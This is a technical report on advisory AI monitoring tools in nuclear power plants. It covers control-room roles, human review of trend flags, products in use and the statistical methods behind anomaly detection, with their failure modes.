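# AI monitoring agents in nuclear plant control rooms: advisory roles, human oversight of alerts and how trend-flagging fails

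## The reactor control room, its licensed operators and its alarms

AI monitoring tools for nuclear power plants compare sensor readings with a model of normal behaviour and notify people when a trend departs from it. Some also suggest a cause. They are added to a control room that already has automatic controls, a very large alarm system and a crew whose licences and written procedures define their duties. How the control room runs largely determines who should receive a tool's notices and the consequences of a wrong one.

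### The crew and its procedures

A plant's main control room houses the instruments and controls for the reactor and its safety systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies how people work there. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, an NRC research report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, cites an earlier count of more than 8,000 displays and controls in a typical room, including over 1,000 annunciator tiles, about 700 indicators and trend recorders, and over 2,000 switches. An annunciator tile is a small backlit window labeled with the name of one alarm condition. It lights up, usually with a sound, when that condition occurs.

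In the United States, the people who run the reactor hold personal licences from the NRC. A reactor operator may work the controls, meaning any apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die away). A senior reactor operator may also direct the licensed work of others. A shift supervisor, called a shift manager at some plants, normally holds a senior licence and is responsible for the whole unit during the shift. Licensed staff must be in the control room whenever the reactor is not shut down or being refuelled. Field operators, maintenance staff and engineers work elsewhere on the site. An engineer who knows more about a particular pump than anyone in the control room may still have no authority to touch the reactor's controls.

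Written procedures guide most of what the crew does. An alarm-response procedure covers one alarm and lists its likely causes, the automatic actions that should already have happened, and the checks and steps that follow. Abnormal procedures cover disturbances such as a small leak or the loss of a pump, often while the reactor is still running. The crew uses emergency procedures to bring the plant to a safe state when the reactor has shut down automatically or should have done so.

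Watkins and colleagues reproduced this kind of work on a simulator, where one senior reactor operator and two reactor operators followed an emergency procedure for a loss of all alternating-current power. The researchers sorted the steps into checking (find a gauge or switch and verify its state), detection (keep watching an instrument for an abnormal value) and response implementation (move a control to produce a prescribed change). Earlier studies at the same facility had found that detection imposed the highest workload and was the most prone to lapses of attention over time. A monitoring tool takes over detection, which is a large part of the case for using one.

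The crew therefore has a written response for each alarm, but has one for an AI tool's notice only if the plant writes it. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, 2020) advises that procedures should guide how the crew works with any automated system, including what to do when the system degrades or fails.

### Process control, the protection system and the crew

Three layers act on the plant, and they differ in speed and in how much judgement they involve.

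Ordinary process control keeps the plant steady from moment to moment. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where water in a separate circuit boils and the steam drives the turbine. An automatic controller adjusts the flow of feedwater to keep the water level in each steam generator within a set band. The operators supervise the controller, and if the display shows the target band and the level is outside it, they know that something is wrong.

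The protection system is separate from this. When a measured value such as pressure passes a defined limit, the system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction, which engineers call a scram or a reactor trip. Other systems start emergency cooling, and all of these actions happen without operator input. According to the NRC's guidelines, they are automated because operators cannot carry them out reliably in the time available, and the operator's main role is to back up the automatic systems if they fail.

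The crew handles the rest, especially situations that no one reduced to a rule in advance. They start up and shut down equipment, diagnose disturbances, choose the applicable procedure and intervene when an automatic system fails. Because their actions change the state of the plant in real time, they are part of the control loop, just as the feedwater controller is.

A monitoring tool in an advisory role belongs to none of the three layers. It informs or recommends but cannot operate equipment, and a person decides what to do. Its errors can affect the plant only if someone believes them. This protects the plant only partly, because a crew that misunderstands the plant's condition can undo what the automatic systems have done correctly.

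### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressuriser, the tank that regulates that pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor scrammed. Up to this point, the plant had responded as its designers intended.

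In the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve that should have closed within seconds stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, which was high and rising even as the reactor lost water. Emergency pumps had started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators cut back the flow because they feared the pressuriser would fill completely. The core overheated and partly melted.

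More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, according to the official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, and the control room had no means of suppressing the unimportant ones. The commission's findings also cite a shift supervisor's testimony that the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so a lit alarm did not stand out even on an ordinary day. One of the operators on duty that night later said the alarm panel had given him no useful information.

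The inquiry did not accept that operator error explained much about the accident, although other investigators gave it as the cause. It agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling running, but it pointed to poor training, confusing procedures and a control room ill-suited to accidents. It also found that an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned of the same mistake 13 months earlier, after a similar event at another plant, and that no new instructions had followed. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) largely agrees, and its list of design failures includes similar alarms that operators could not tell apart.

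The crew needed to know the valve's position and whether water covered the core, not another alarm. Some of that information could have come from combining readings already on display. The crew could see pressure and temperature, but nothing showed directly that together they meant the cooling water was turning to steam. Monitoring software can easily combine readings this way.

One of the plant's procedures gave a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve as the sign that the valve was open. But a small leak normally kept the pipe hot, and the shift supervisor had seen readings of about 198°F and occasionally a little over 200°F. That night the temperature reached 285°F. A comparison with the pipe's past readings would have shown at once that this was abnormal. But the supervisor thought the pipe was hot because the valve had just opened, and that it would take time to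 cool. He might have explained away a computer's alert as readily as he did the gauge reading.

### A fixed-limit alarm and a trend flag

The plant's alarm system mostly works by fixed limits, lighting a tile when a value crosses one. A trend flag comes from comparing the value with what it should be under present conditions. The idea is not new. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* lists on-line condition monitoring and anomaly detection among the classic uses of machine learning in reactor operation and maintenance, a field where research goes back several decades.

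A pump bearing shows the difference (the numbers here are invented for illustration). Suppose that a healthy bearing runs at 60°C and that its alarm limit is 90°C. Its lubrication begins to fail, and it warms by half a degree a day. The alarm will stay silent for 60 days. Now suppose that a program also estimates, from the pump's load and the temperatures of the cooling water and the room, what the bearing temperature should be. The difference between the two is the residual:

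residual = measured temperature − expected temperature

If the program raises a flag once the residual has stayed above 5°C for two days, the flag comes on day 12, when the bearing is at 66°C and nearly seven weeks remain before the alarm. Maintenance staff can order a part and choose a convenient time to fit it.

Lowering the alarm limit to 65°C would not achieve the same thing, because a healthy bearing might reach 70°C on a hot day at full load, and the alarm would then sound for much of the summer. The model can react to small changes that heat and load don't explain.

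A flag is harder to check than an alarm. Anyone can confirm an alarm by looking at the gauge to see whether the temperature is above 90°C, but a flag is only as good as the model's estimate. It can go wrong in two ways. A false alert is a flag on a healthy bearing, which can happen when the pump is running in a way the model has never covered. A missed fault is a bearing failure with no flag, or with one that comes too late for anyone to act on. A lower threshold reduces missed faults but increases false alerts. At 2°C, for example, the program would catch the failing bearing earlier but would also flag more healthy ones.

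Both errors affect reactor operators differently from engineers. An engineer with seven weeks to act has time to investigate a doubtful flag, but an operator who does so during a disturbance, with alarm tiles lighting up across the panel, has to take attention from something else.

### Two scales for how much the machine does

The NRC has published two scales that help classify such a tool. The older one, in NUREG-0700, covers all automation, with or without AI. Watkins and colleagues describe its five levels roughly as follows.

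| Level | The machine | The operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Does nothing automatically | Perform every task |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform the others by hand |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Monitor closely, approve actions, may intervene |
| 4. Operation by exception | Runs by itself except in specified situations | Approve critical decisions, may intervene |
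| 5. Autonomous operation | Runs entirely by itself; operators cannot normally disable it | Monitor, and back it up where possible |

The other scale is in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The NRC describes the levels as notional and says higher ones may call for closer regulatory scrutiny.

| Level | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| 0. AI not used | No AI or autonomy in the system or process |
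| 1. Insight | AI assists human decisions in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
| 2. Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and carries them out |
| 3. Operation | AI decides and acts, and people supervise |
| 4. Fully autonomous | AI operates and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight |

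The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. An automatic scram fits Level 5 in NUREG-0700, since the protection system acts entirely by itself, but the same system is at Level 0 on the AI scale. The NRC treats it as automation, which follows rules that people wrote in advance, and reserves "autonomous" for systems whose training on data determines when they act and what they do.

An advisory tool fits best at Level 2 of NUREG-0700, shared operation, where the software does part of the monitoring, and perhaps some of the diagnosis, while people do the rest. The fit is loose because a single level has to cover several different jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scheme in 2000 that separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allows a different degree of automation for each. Under that scheme, a trend-flagging system can be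 highly automated in gathering and analysing information but not automated at all in acting on it.

The tool's level on the AI scale depends on how the plant uses the flag. If the bearing flag goes to a maintenance planner, and the pump does not affect safety or control, the tool is at Level 1. If the same software advises the control room to stop a pump that cools the reactor, it is at Level 2.

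A tool is no longer advisory at Level 3 on either scale. Under operation by consent, the machine carries out an action once an operator has approved it. At Level 3 of the AI scale, the machine also makes the decision. A button that let the operator accept a recommendation and have the software stop the pump would be a small addition to the screen, but it would connect the tool to the plant's equipment and make it part of the control loop.

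## Where AI monitoring tools are used and who receives their flags

An advisory tool can appear on a screen in front of the reactor operators or in an engineering office miles away. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) sorts the possible positions by their relation to the control loop. Andreas Bye works in Norway on the Halden project, an international research programme on people and technology in nuclear plants. He argues that a plant should decide who will use a system's output, and for what purpose, before setting the technical requirements.

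### Positions inside and outside the control loop

The innermost position is ordinary process control, where a machine-learning controller would do a job such as holding the level in a tank. Bye cites a chemical-industry case where a conventional controller could not do this and a trained one then worked perfectly. Nobody reads the controller's output before it takes effect, so if it is wrong, a valve moves the wrong way and the operators find out from the plant's behaviour. Bye thinks a nuclear plant might still accept such a controller if it has few enough inputs and outputs for engineers to test it properly, and if separate safety systems can deal with the consequences of a failure.

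Automatic control need not involve AI. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Purdue University engineers adjusted their reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first in the United States. The experiment used a university reactor rather than one at a power station.

Bye sees much less room for AI in the safety system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Engineers make that system dependable by using different kinds of equipment for the same job, keeping analogue backups, and proving mathematically that the software meets its specification. The industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment there. Some engineers propose running AI in parallel with a traditional system, so that the safety case depends only on the traditional one.

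A tool in the control room would help operators understand the plant or decide what to do. It might filter alarms during a disturbance, suggest a diagnosis or guide the crew through a procedure. Bye asks whether such a diagnosis would always have to be right or could serve as a list of possible causes for the crew to explore. He also asks whether operators would trust the tool when it is wrong and doubt its correct answers.

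Maintenance lies outside the control loop. The usual user is a system engineer, who looks after a group of equipment such as the feedwater pumps but does not have to watch the plant from minute to minute. Bye expects human oversight to be easier here because the engineer has more time, and he notes that lighter regulation lets plants adopt new methods sooner. The Halden project began using early machine learning in the 1990s to check sensor readings and instrument calibration.

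The table summarises the four positions. Bye gives no figures for the time available, so the times are rough estimates.

| Position | Who uses the output | Time to question it | What a wrong output can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic process control | Nobody before it takes effect; operators supervise | Seconds | Disturb a flow, a level or the reactor's power until the crew or the protection system steps in |
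| Safety system | Nobody before it takes effect; operators back it up | Almost none | Shut down a healthy reactor, or fail to shut down one in trouble |
| Beside the operators | The control-room crew | Minutes, sometimes hours | Lead the crew to a wrong diagnosis or action, or take their attention from a real problem |
| Outside the control loop | System engineers, maintenance planners, monitoring analysts | Usually days or weeks | Waste maintenance work, delay a repair or leave a hidden fault in place |

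Bye also considers an AI system that bypasses the control room and runs the plant itself. He can imagine such a system in a very remote place, even on the moon, where the worst accident would harm few people. He expects ordinary plants to continue to need human oversight.

Engineers outside the control loop don't always have days to think. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes a team reviewing inspection data at two in the morning during a maintenance outage, when any delay in their work holds up the whole schedule. The time pressure doesn't endanger the reactor, but the people checking the software's output still have to hurry.

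### Engineers and fleet monitoring centres

Most of the AI monitoring that plants use is for maintenance. A plant stores its sensor readings in a database called a historian. A trend-flagging program analyses these readings and sends its flags to an engineer at the station or to a fleet monitoring centre, which covers several reactors from one place. The centre's analysts check the flags first and contact a station about the ones that seem real, so a false alert may take an hour of an analyst's time and never reach the plant.

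Nuclear Engineering International traces one line of this practice to the late 1980s, when the American supplier Curtiss-Wright developed a pattern-recognition program and tested it with Argonne National Laboratory at an experimental reactor. Computers at the time were too slow to run it across a whole fleet of reactors.

PSEG Nuclear, a utility in New Jersey, has its own monitoring and diagnostic centre. It worked with Idaho National Laboratory and the engineering firm PKMJ on a project that included a pilot of condition-based monitoring, in which a plant services equipment when its condition calls for it instead of on fixed dates (Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021). The vendor KCF Technologies says staff at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania installed its wireless vibration sensors, which it promotes alongside round-the-clock remote monitoring and diagnosis.

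Engineers benefit mostly from having fewer readings to review. Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, says in Picot's IAEA article on AI in nuclear power, *利用人工智能提高核能生产*, that analysts can concentrate on the small share of readings that may be irregular. They still have to judge those readings, and one person may not have all the knowledge needed. Shumaker, a specialist quoted in Reuters Events' *Reactor analytics drives nuclear industry towards machine learning*, warned that experienced plant engineers may not know how the monitoring methods work, while people who know the methods may be poor at recognising a particular fault.

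The most specific public claim of success concerns the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, where the owner, Constellation, worked with Blue Wave AI Labs. Verdantix's *Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI* reports that AI tools flagged badly calibrated sensors before they led to power reductions, which saved millions of dollars in lost generation. Constellation is extending the pilot to its other plants, and Verdantix gives a projected saving of $80 million over three years. Verdantix is a consultancy, and there is no known independent check of either figure.

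Argonne National Laboratory, by contrast, describes utilities' experience with installed anomaly detection as "less than satisfactory", because engineers who make the software sensitive enough to catch faults also get too many false alerts. Argonne develops its own diagnostic methods, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing ones. Its criticism is still compatible with the Limerick account, because avoiding one power reduction can be worth a great deal of money even if the software also produces many useless flags.

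Judging whether a tool's successes reflect accuracy or luck would require a plant's own counts of the models it runs, the flags they raise in a week, the flags that were real faults, and the faults the software missed. A search in October 2026 found no plant or utility that publishes these counts. The public evidence therefore consists of individual successes and general complaints, neither of which gives the precision of the flags (the share that correspond to a real fault).

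### Equipment AI and NIVA

Companies use the phrase "AI for nuclear plants" for different kinds of products. Of two launched in the summer of 2026, one works with sensor readings and the other searches documents.

Nuclearn (2026), a company in Phoenix, announced Equipment AI on 30 July. The product combines sensor data from the historian with written records such as work orders, operator logs, procedures and condition reports (forms on which staff record problems). For example, if a pump's vibration rises, a conventional program would show an engineer the trend. Equipment AI is meant to add that a crew replaced the pump's coupling two years ago after a similar rise.

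In its announcement, Nuclearn presents engineers as the main users but also promises to help "teams" manage alarms in real time. The company says the product is already running at several nuclear plants and has significantly improved alarm response time and the speed of diagnosis. It doesn't name the plants or give figures for either improvement or for wrong diagnoses. Nobody independent of the seller appears to have tested these claims. Speed alone would be a weak measure even with figures, because a faster diagnosis is an improvement only if it is also correct.

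NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, responds only when a user asks a question and doesn't monitor sensor readings or raise flags. Its developer, Atomic Canyon, launched it in August 2026 in cooperation with the industry bodies EPRI, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Energy Institute. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants. One answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and the other finds accounts of relevant past events at nuclear plants. Staff at Constellation and other companies tried them for six months before the launch.

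A third assistant, for troubleshooting, is still in development, and Atomic Canyon aims to begin a pilot before the end of 2026. This assistant could bring NIVA closer to diagnosis. The company also sells a separate platform, Neutron, which connects to an individual station's procedures and maintenance history. It installed Neutron at the Diablo Canyon plant in California under an arrangement announced in November 2024.

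Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and that most had accepted. The report mainly describes AI used to search records and prepare paperwork. It gives no count of reactors that use AI to monitor equipment, and it states that the language models from Nuclearn and NIVA send their output to people and are kept well away from plant operations.

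That last statement fits NIVA, a search engine for regulations, better than Equipment AI. Equipment AI may control nothing, but it is closer to operations because it reads current sensor data and helps people respond to alarms.

The word "agent" can mislead in a similar way. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) uses it for tools that staff at the utility Southern Nuclear have built with Microsoft's Copilot, including one that managers use to review plant performance measures. In this report, a monitoring agent would watch plant data continuously and raise flags without being asked.

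### Control-room crews

Short searches of English and Chinese sources in October 2026 found no operating power reactor that gives its control-room crew flags from a machine-learning system or a language-model agent. They did not cover Korean, Russian, Japanese or French sources, and a plant might use such a tool without announcing it.

In the nuclear industry, "operator" can mean the company that runs a plant, its staff in general, or the licensed person at the controls. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory says the industry uses AI to alert operators to conditions, and he compares it to a car's collision warning. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a help to plant operators. Neither article makes clear that "operators" means the control-room crew. Primer also says the industry would not use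 AI for safety-related functions.

The closest cases found so far are in China and involve inspection rounds. The Sanmen plant has begun using a system of robots and drones whose name indicates that it is for the "on-duty operator", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The system does rounds that people used to make on foot. At Hongyanhe, the magazine also reported, a wheeled robot gathers readings from more than 1,100 points, and software assesses the equipment's condition and issues warnings. The magazine did not report who receives them. If they go straight to the shift crew, Hongyanhe would be an exception, at least for field equipment.

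Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to the plant simulators used to train control-room operators, according to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. A wrong output in a simulator can't affect a reactor, but it can teach an operator a bad habit.

Regulators and companies are still working out what a wider monitoring system would involve. In RegLab, a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), they examine a new technology together before a plant adopts it. The first full cycle, in 2025, considered AI that would watch live data from many sensors for departures from normal behaviour. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* calls this a "forward-looking hypothetical use case", presumably because of its scale and closeness to live operation. Engineers already monitor individual machines this way. Participants drafted a mock safety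 case, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), and the NEA planned more work on AI in operational support for 2026 and 2027 (OECD NEA, 2025).

Some people in the industry want the control room to be the last place to adopt AI. Reuters Events' *AI finds a place in nuclear O&M* describes AI as neither ready for the control room nor desirable there, and quotes an expert who would rather begin with uses that save money and carry less risk. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said he does not expect AI to make decisions about plant operation in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*.

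### From an engineer's flag to the control room

Even when the software runs in an engineering office, its output can influence what the control room crew does. An engineer who believes that a machine is about to fail will phone the crew, who may then change the state of the plant.

The following example is invented because no documented case of such a call was found. It uses the earlier pump bearing, which normally runs at 60°C and has an alarm limit of 90°C. Suppose the pump is one of two that supply water to the steam generators, and that one alone cannot supply enough at full power.

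1. On Thursday the program flags the bearing at 66°C. An analyst at the fleet monitoring centre finds nothing in the pump's load or the room temperature to explain the rise, and passes the flag to the pump's system engineer.
2. The bearing has been warming by half a degree a day, so the engineer expects it to stay below the alarm limit for nearly seven weeks. She asks for an oil sample and orders a replacement bearing. Nobody in the control room has to do anything.
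3. On Saturday night the reading starts to climb by 1°C an hour. When it reaches 72°C, the analyst calculates that it could pass the alarm limit in 18 hours, and he phones the shift manager.
4. The alarm tile for the bearing is dark, so the alarm-response procedure does not apply. A reactor operator calls up the temperature and confirms that it is 72°C. But the crew's display has no expected value, and they have to take the analyst's word that 72°C is abnormal.
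5. The shift manager sends a field operator to look at the pump. He could wait for the alarm. He decides against it because a bearing that seized at full power would stop the pump suddenly, and he would rather stop it in an orderly way.
6. The crew lowers the reactor's power until one pump can supply enough water, and then stops the other.

The program is never wired to the plant's controls, but from the phone call onwards its output influences the plant in real time, which is Bye's test for being in the control loop. The software has not changed since Thursday, but its flag now has a different user, who must judge it in hours instead of weeks.

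Suppose instead that the bearing was healthy and the temperature sensor was drifting. The crew's display and the program take their readings from the same sensor, so the check in step 4 would show the same wrong temperature. The field operator could catch the error by measuring the bearing with a handheld thermometer. Without that measurement, the crew would cut power for a pump that had nothing wrong with it.

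The phone call can also leave out information the crew needs. The analyst may know that this model has raised three false alerts since spring, or that it has little data from pumps running at this load. If he says only that the bearing is failing, the shift manager takes his estimate as fact.

Bye describes a more direct route, in which a plant uses an offline system to give live advice. For example, an assistant that finds past events for engineers could also find them for a crew during a disturbance. He also considers online expert centres, where specialists outside the control room could change the process themselves. He would hold both to the same requirements as an advisory system inside the control loop. Under that rule, NIVA could remain an office tool when an engineer uses it to prepare a report, but it would have to meet those requirements if a shift supervisor asked it what to do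 about a falling water level.

Some errors affect the plant much more slowly, through maintenance. A false alert can lead mechanics to open a healthy standby pump and reassemble it badly, and a missed fault can lead a planner to postpone work that the pump needed. Safety analysts call the result a latent failure because it stays hidden until somebody needs the equipment. The crew might discover it months later, when they try to start the pump during an emergency.

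## How sensor readings become a trend flag, and how the method fails

A trend-flagging program like the one in the pump example cleans the raw readings, estimates what each reading should be, subtracts the estimate from the measurement, tests whether the difference persists, and raises a flag if it does. Each step depends on assumptions about the plant, and the method fails when one of those assumptions stops being true.

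### Cleaning the data

Sensors report at different rates and sometimes drop out, so the software first arranges their readings in a table with one row for each moment. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps as lining up the time stamps, filling gaps, and finding and correcting erroneous values. The software also rescales each signal so that a flow that varies by hundreds of units doesn't count for far more than a temperature that varies by three degrees.

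Cleaning the data can remove evidence of a fault. If a bearing temperature jumps from 60°C to 140°C for ten seconds and then returns, a cleaning rule will probably delete the jump as an electrical glitch. This is usually correct, but the jump could be the first sign of a loose connection in the sensor. Filling a gap with a straight line between the readings on either side leaves out anything unusual that happened during the gap.

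Sensor records can have many gaps. *Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Production Based on Neural Normal Stochastic Process* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Chinese plant data in which roughly 10 to 14% of the time steps were missing at least one reading. Each sensor's readings were invalid less than 10% of the time, but the plant's system discarded the whole row when one value was absent. The researchers built a neural network that reads the incomplete record directly, because they thought filling the gaps could hide anomalies.

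### Kernel regression

The software then needs an estimate of what each sensor should read under present conditions. Kernel regression gets it from a library of past readings, taken when the equipment was healthy. Each entry in the library is a complete set of readings from one moment, such as a pump's load, flow, vibration and temperatures. The estimate is a weighted average of these stored states:

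estimate = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2h²)

Here xᵢ is a stored state, dᵢ is its distance from the current readings, and h is a bandwidth that the engineer chooses. The weight falls quickly with distance, from 0.61 at h to 0.14 at 2h and 0.01 at 3h. If the bandwidth is very small, the estimate depends on a handful of near-identical moments and copies their noise, but if it is very large, the estimate mixes conditions that have little in common, such as those of the same pump in January and July.

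The version that plants use most for this purpose is auto-associative kernel regression. The same sensors supply its input and output, so each sensor's reading helps determine its own estimate and the others'. Seibert and Hines (2007) evaluated models of this kind, which EPRI had developed, on three sets of nuclear plant sensors. One set measured the water level in the pressuriser, the same measurement that misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

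An engineer who doubts an estimate can look up the stored states with the largest weights and judge whether they came from comparable days. Because the estimate is a weighted average, it can never fall outside the range of the stored values. If the highest healthy bearing temperature in the library is 68°C, the expected temperature will never exceed 68°C, however hard the pump is working.

### What neural networks change

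A neural network replaces the library with a mathematical function. Training adjusts the many numbers in this function until it closely reproduces healthy readings. A common design, the autoencoder, compresses the readings into a smaller set of values and then reconstructs the originals from them. This works only if the readings keep their usual relationships, such as bearing temperature rising with load. When a reading breaks such a relationship, the reconstruction is poor and the residual is large.

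Networks can also use the order of events. In an example from Yi and colleagues, a temperature sensor near the core responds promptly when a reactor raises power, but one in a distant auxiliary system may take minutes or even hours. Basic kernel regression compares readings from a single moment, so it may treat this normal delay as an unusual combination of readings. The researchers used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to compare stretches of time across all the sensors.

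With a neural network, an engineer can no longer look up the past days behind an estimate. The network's estimates can be badly and unpredictably wrong under conditions outside its training data. A very flexible network may also reconstruct a faulty reading almost as well as a healthy one, leaving a residual too small to raise a flag.

With 30 sensors there are 30 residuals at each moment, and the software has to decide whether together they are unusual. Yi and colleagues combined them into one number, the Mahalanobis distance:

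D = (r − r̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − r̄)

In this formula, r is the list of current residuals, r̄ is their average in healthy data, and S is a table of how much each residual normally varies and how much they vary together. A 2°C residual therefore raises the result a lot for a sensor that usually stays within half a degree of its estimate, and very little for a noisy one. The result also rises when two residuals that normally move together start to move apart. The researchers set their threshold using healthy data they had kept out of training, because a network's errors are usually larger on new data than on its training data.

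### The sequential probability ratio test

One large residual is weak evidence, since sensors are noisy. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up the evidence from successive readings until there is enough to decide. A US patent, *Expert system for online surveillance of nuclear reactor coolant pumps*, applied it to the large pumps that circulate water through a reactor.

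Before running the test, an engineer chooses a shift, M, that would be worth knowing about. If the equipment is healthy, its residuals scatter around zero. If the shift is present, they scatter around M. In both cases the noise has the same variance, s². For each residual r, the software calculates how much more probable that value is with the shift than without it, and takes the logarithm. When the noise follows a normal distribution, the r² terms cancel:

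ln [exp(−(r − M)² / 2s²) / exp(−r² / 2s²)] = (M/s²)(r − M/2)

The software adds this amount to a running sum, which rises when the residual is above M/2 and falls when it is below. The software raises a flag when the sum reaches ln((1 − β)/α). When the sum falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), the software gives the result "normal" and resets the sum to zero for a new test. The engineer chooses α, the chance that a test on healthy equipment ends in a flag, and β, the chance that a test ends in "normal" even though the shift is present.

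With M = 1°C, s = 1°C, α = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the upper limit is ln(0.99/0.001), or about 6.9, and the lower limit is about −4.6. Each reading adds r − 0.5 to the sum. If the bearing is 1°C too warm, the sum rises by 0.5 per reading on average, so it reaches 6.9 after about 14 readings. The table gives approximate results for other shifts.

| True shift | Average change in the sum per reading | Usual result |
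|---|---|---|
| 0°C | −0.5 | "Normal" after about 10 readings |
| 0.2°C | −0.3 | "Normal" in 98 or 99 tests out of 100 |
| 0.5°C | 0 | A flag in about 4 tests out of 10 |
| 1°C | +0.5 | A flag after about 14 readings |
| 2°C | +1.5 | A flag after about 5 readings |

A real, steady shift of 0.2°C is below M/2, so each new reading counts, on average, as evidence that the bearing is healthy. Random noise will still occasionally push a test over the upper limit, but an analyst could easily dismiss that flag as a false alert because the next test will almost certainly end in "normal".

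At this scale a 0.2°C shift hardly matters. Setting M at 10°C to reduce the number of flags matters more, because a bearing that settles 4°C above its expected temperature would then usually pass as normal. Some systems judge the residuals over more than one time scale. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes two data windows, the shorter one meant to catch large, sudden disturbances with very little delay.

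The chosen error rates also allow more false flags than they seem to. A test on healthy equipment lasts about ten readings, and one test in a thousand ends in a false flag. At one reading a minute, each sensor produces a false flag every week or two. This calculation assumes that errors in successive readings are independent. But a model that underestimates the effect of a warm afternoon will be wrong in the same direction for hours, and the test will count the same mistake with every reading.

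### Projecting a trend to a limit

A flag means that something has changed, and the maintenance planner needs to know how long the equipment will last. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, describe a two-stage process in which one model diagnoses a developing fault and another predicts the time to failure. The simplest prediction extends the present trend in a straight line:

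days left = (limit − present temperature) / rise per day

Suppose that a bearing is at 62°C and warming by 0.4°C a day, and that the plant wants to replace it before it reaches 80°C. At that rate, it will warm the remaining 18°C in 45 days. But if the actual rate could be 0.2°C a day higher or lower than the estimate, the bearing could reach 80°C in as few as 30 days or as many as 90, which is 15 days earlier than predicted or 45 days later.

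A week of daily readings, each with 1°C of independent random error, gives a trend with a standard error of about 0.2°C a day. A second week of readings would reduce that to about 0.07°C a day and narrow the estimated remaining time to roughly 33 to 46 days. A planner who can wait the extra week therefore gets a much more precise date, which is a good reason to raise the flag early.

Taking more readings doesn't make a projection reliable if the fault later speeds up. In the earlier example, the pump bearing warmed by half a degree a day until Saturday night and then by a degree an hour. A projection made on Friday would have been wrong by weeks, however precisely the engineer had measured the slope. The software should update its projection with every new reading, and its users should treat the projected date as a reason to plan the work and keep watching the equipment.

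### Results on real plant data

Most published detection rates come from simulators. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* reports that a method based on the Mahalanobis distance recognised 96.61% of readings from simulated accidents and raised false alarms on 0.98% of normal readings. In *核电多回路系统多源传感器异常检测的AAKR‑SPRT方法* (2025), 谢, 成 and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University combined kernel regression with a modified sequential test to find faulty sensors while a simulated plant raised its power. They reported 99.52% accuracy and a detection delay 81.73% shorter than before.

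Such figures may not hold on real equipment. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, applied 11 detectors to a simulated chemical process and to a real facility that uses liquid sodium to carry heat. He added the same types of artificial disturbance to normal data from both, and set each detector to allow false positives on 0.1% of readings. On the simulator, the classical statistical detectors had a 100% detection rate for six of the seven disturbances. On the real facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied between detectors, and neural networks did worst.

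Detectors that ranked high on the simulator tended to rank high on the real facility, but how often each one raised a flag on the simulator did not predict how often it would at the facility. The disturbances imitated cyberattacks, so the exact rates are weak evidence about worn pumps. A plant could use a simulator to choose between methods, but it would have to set the thresholds on its own data and count the flags raised on that data.

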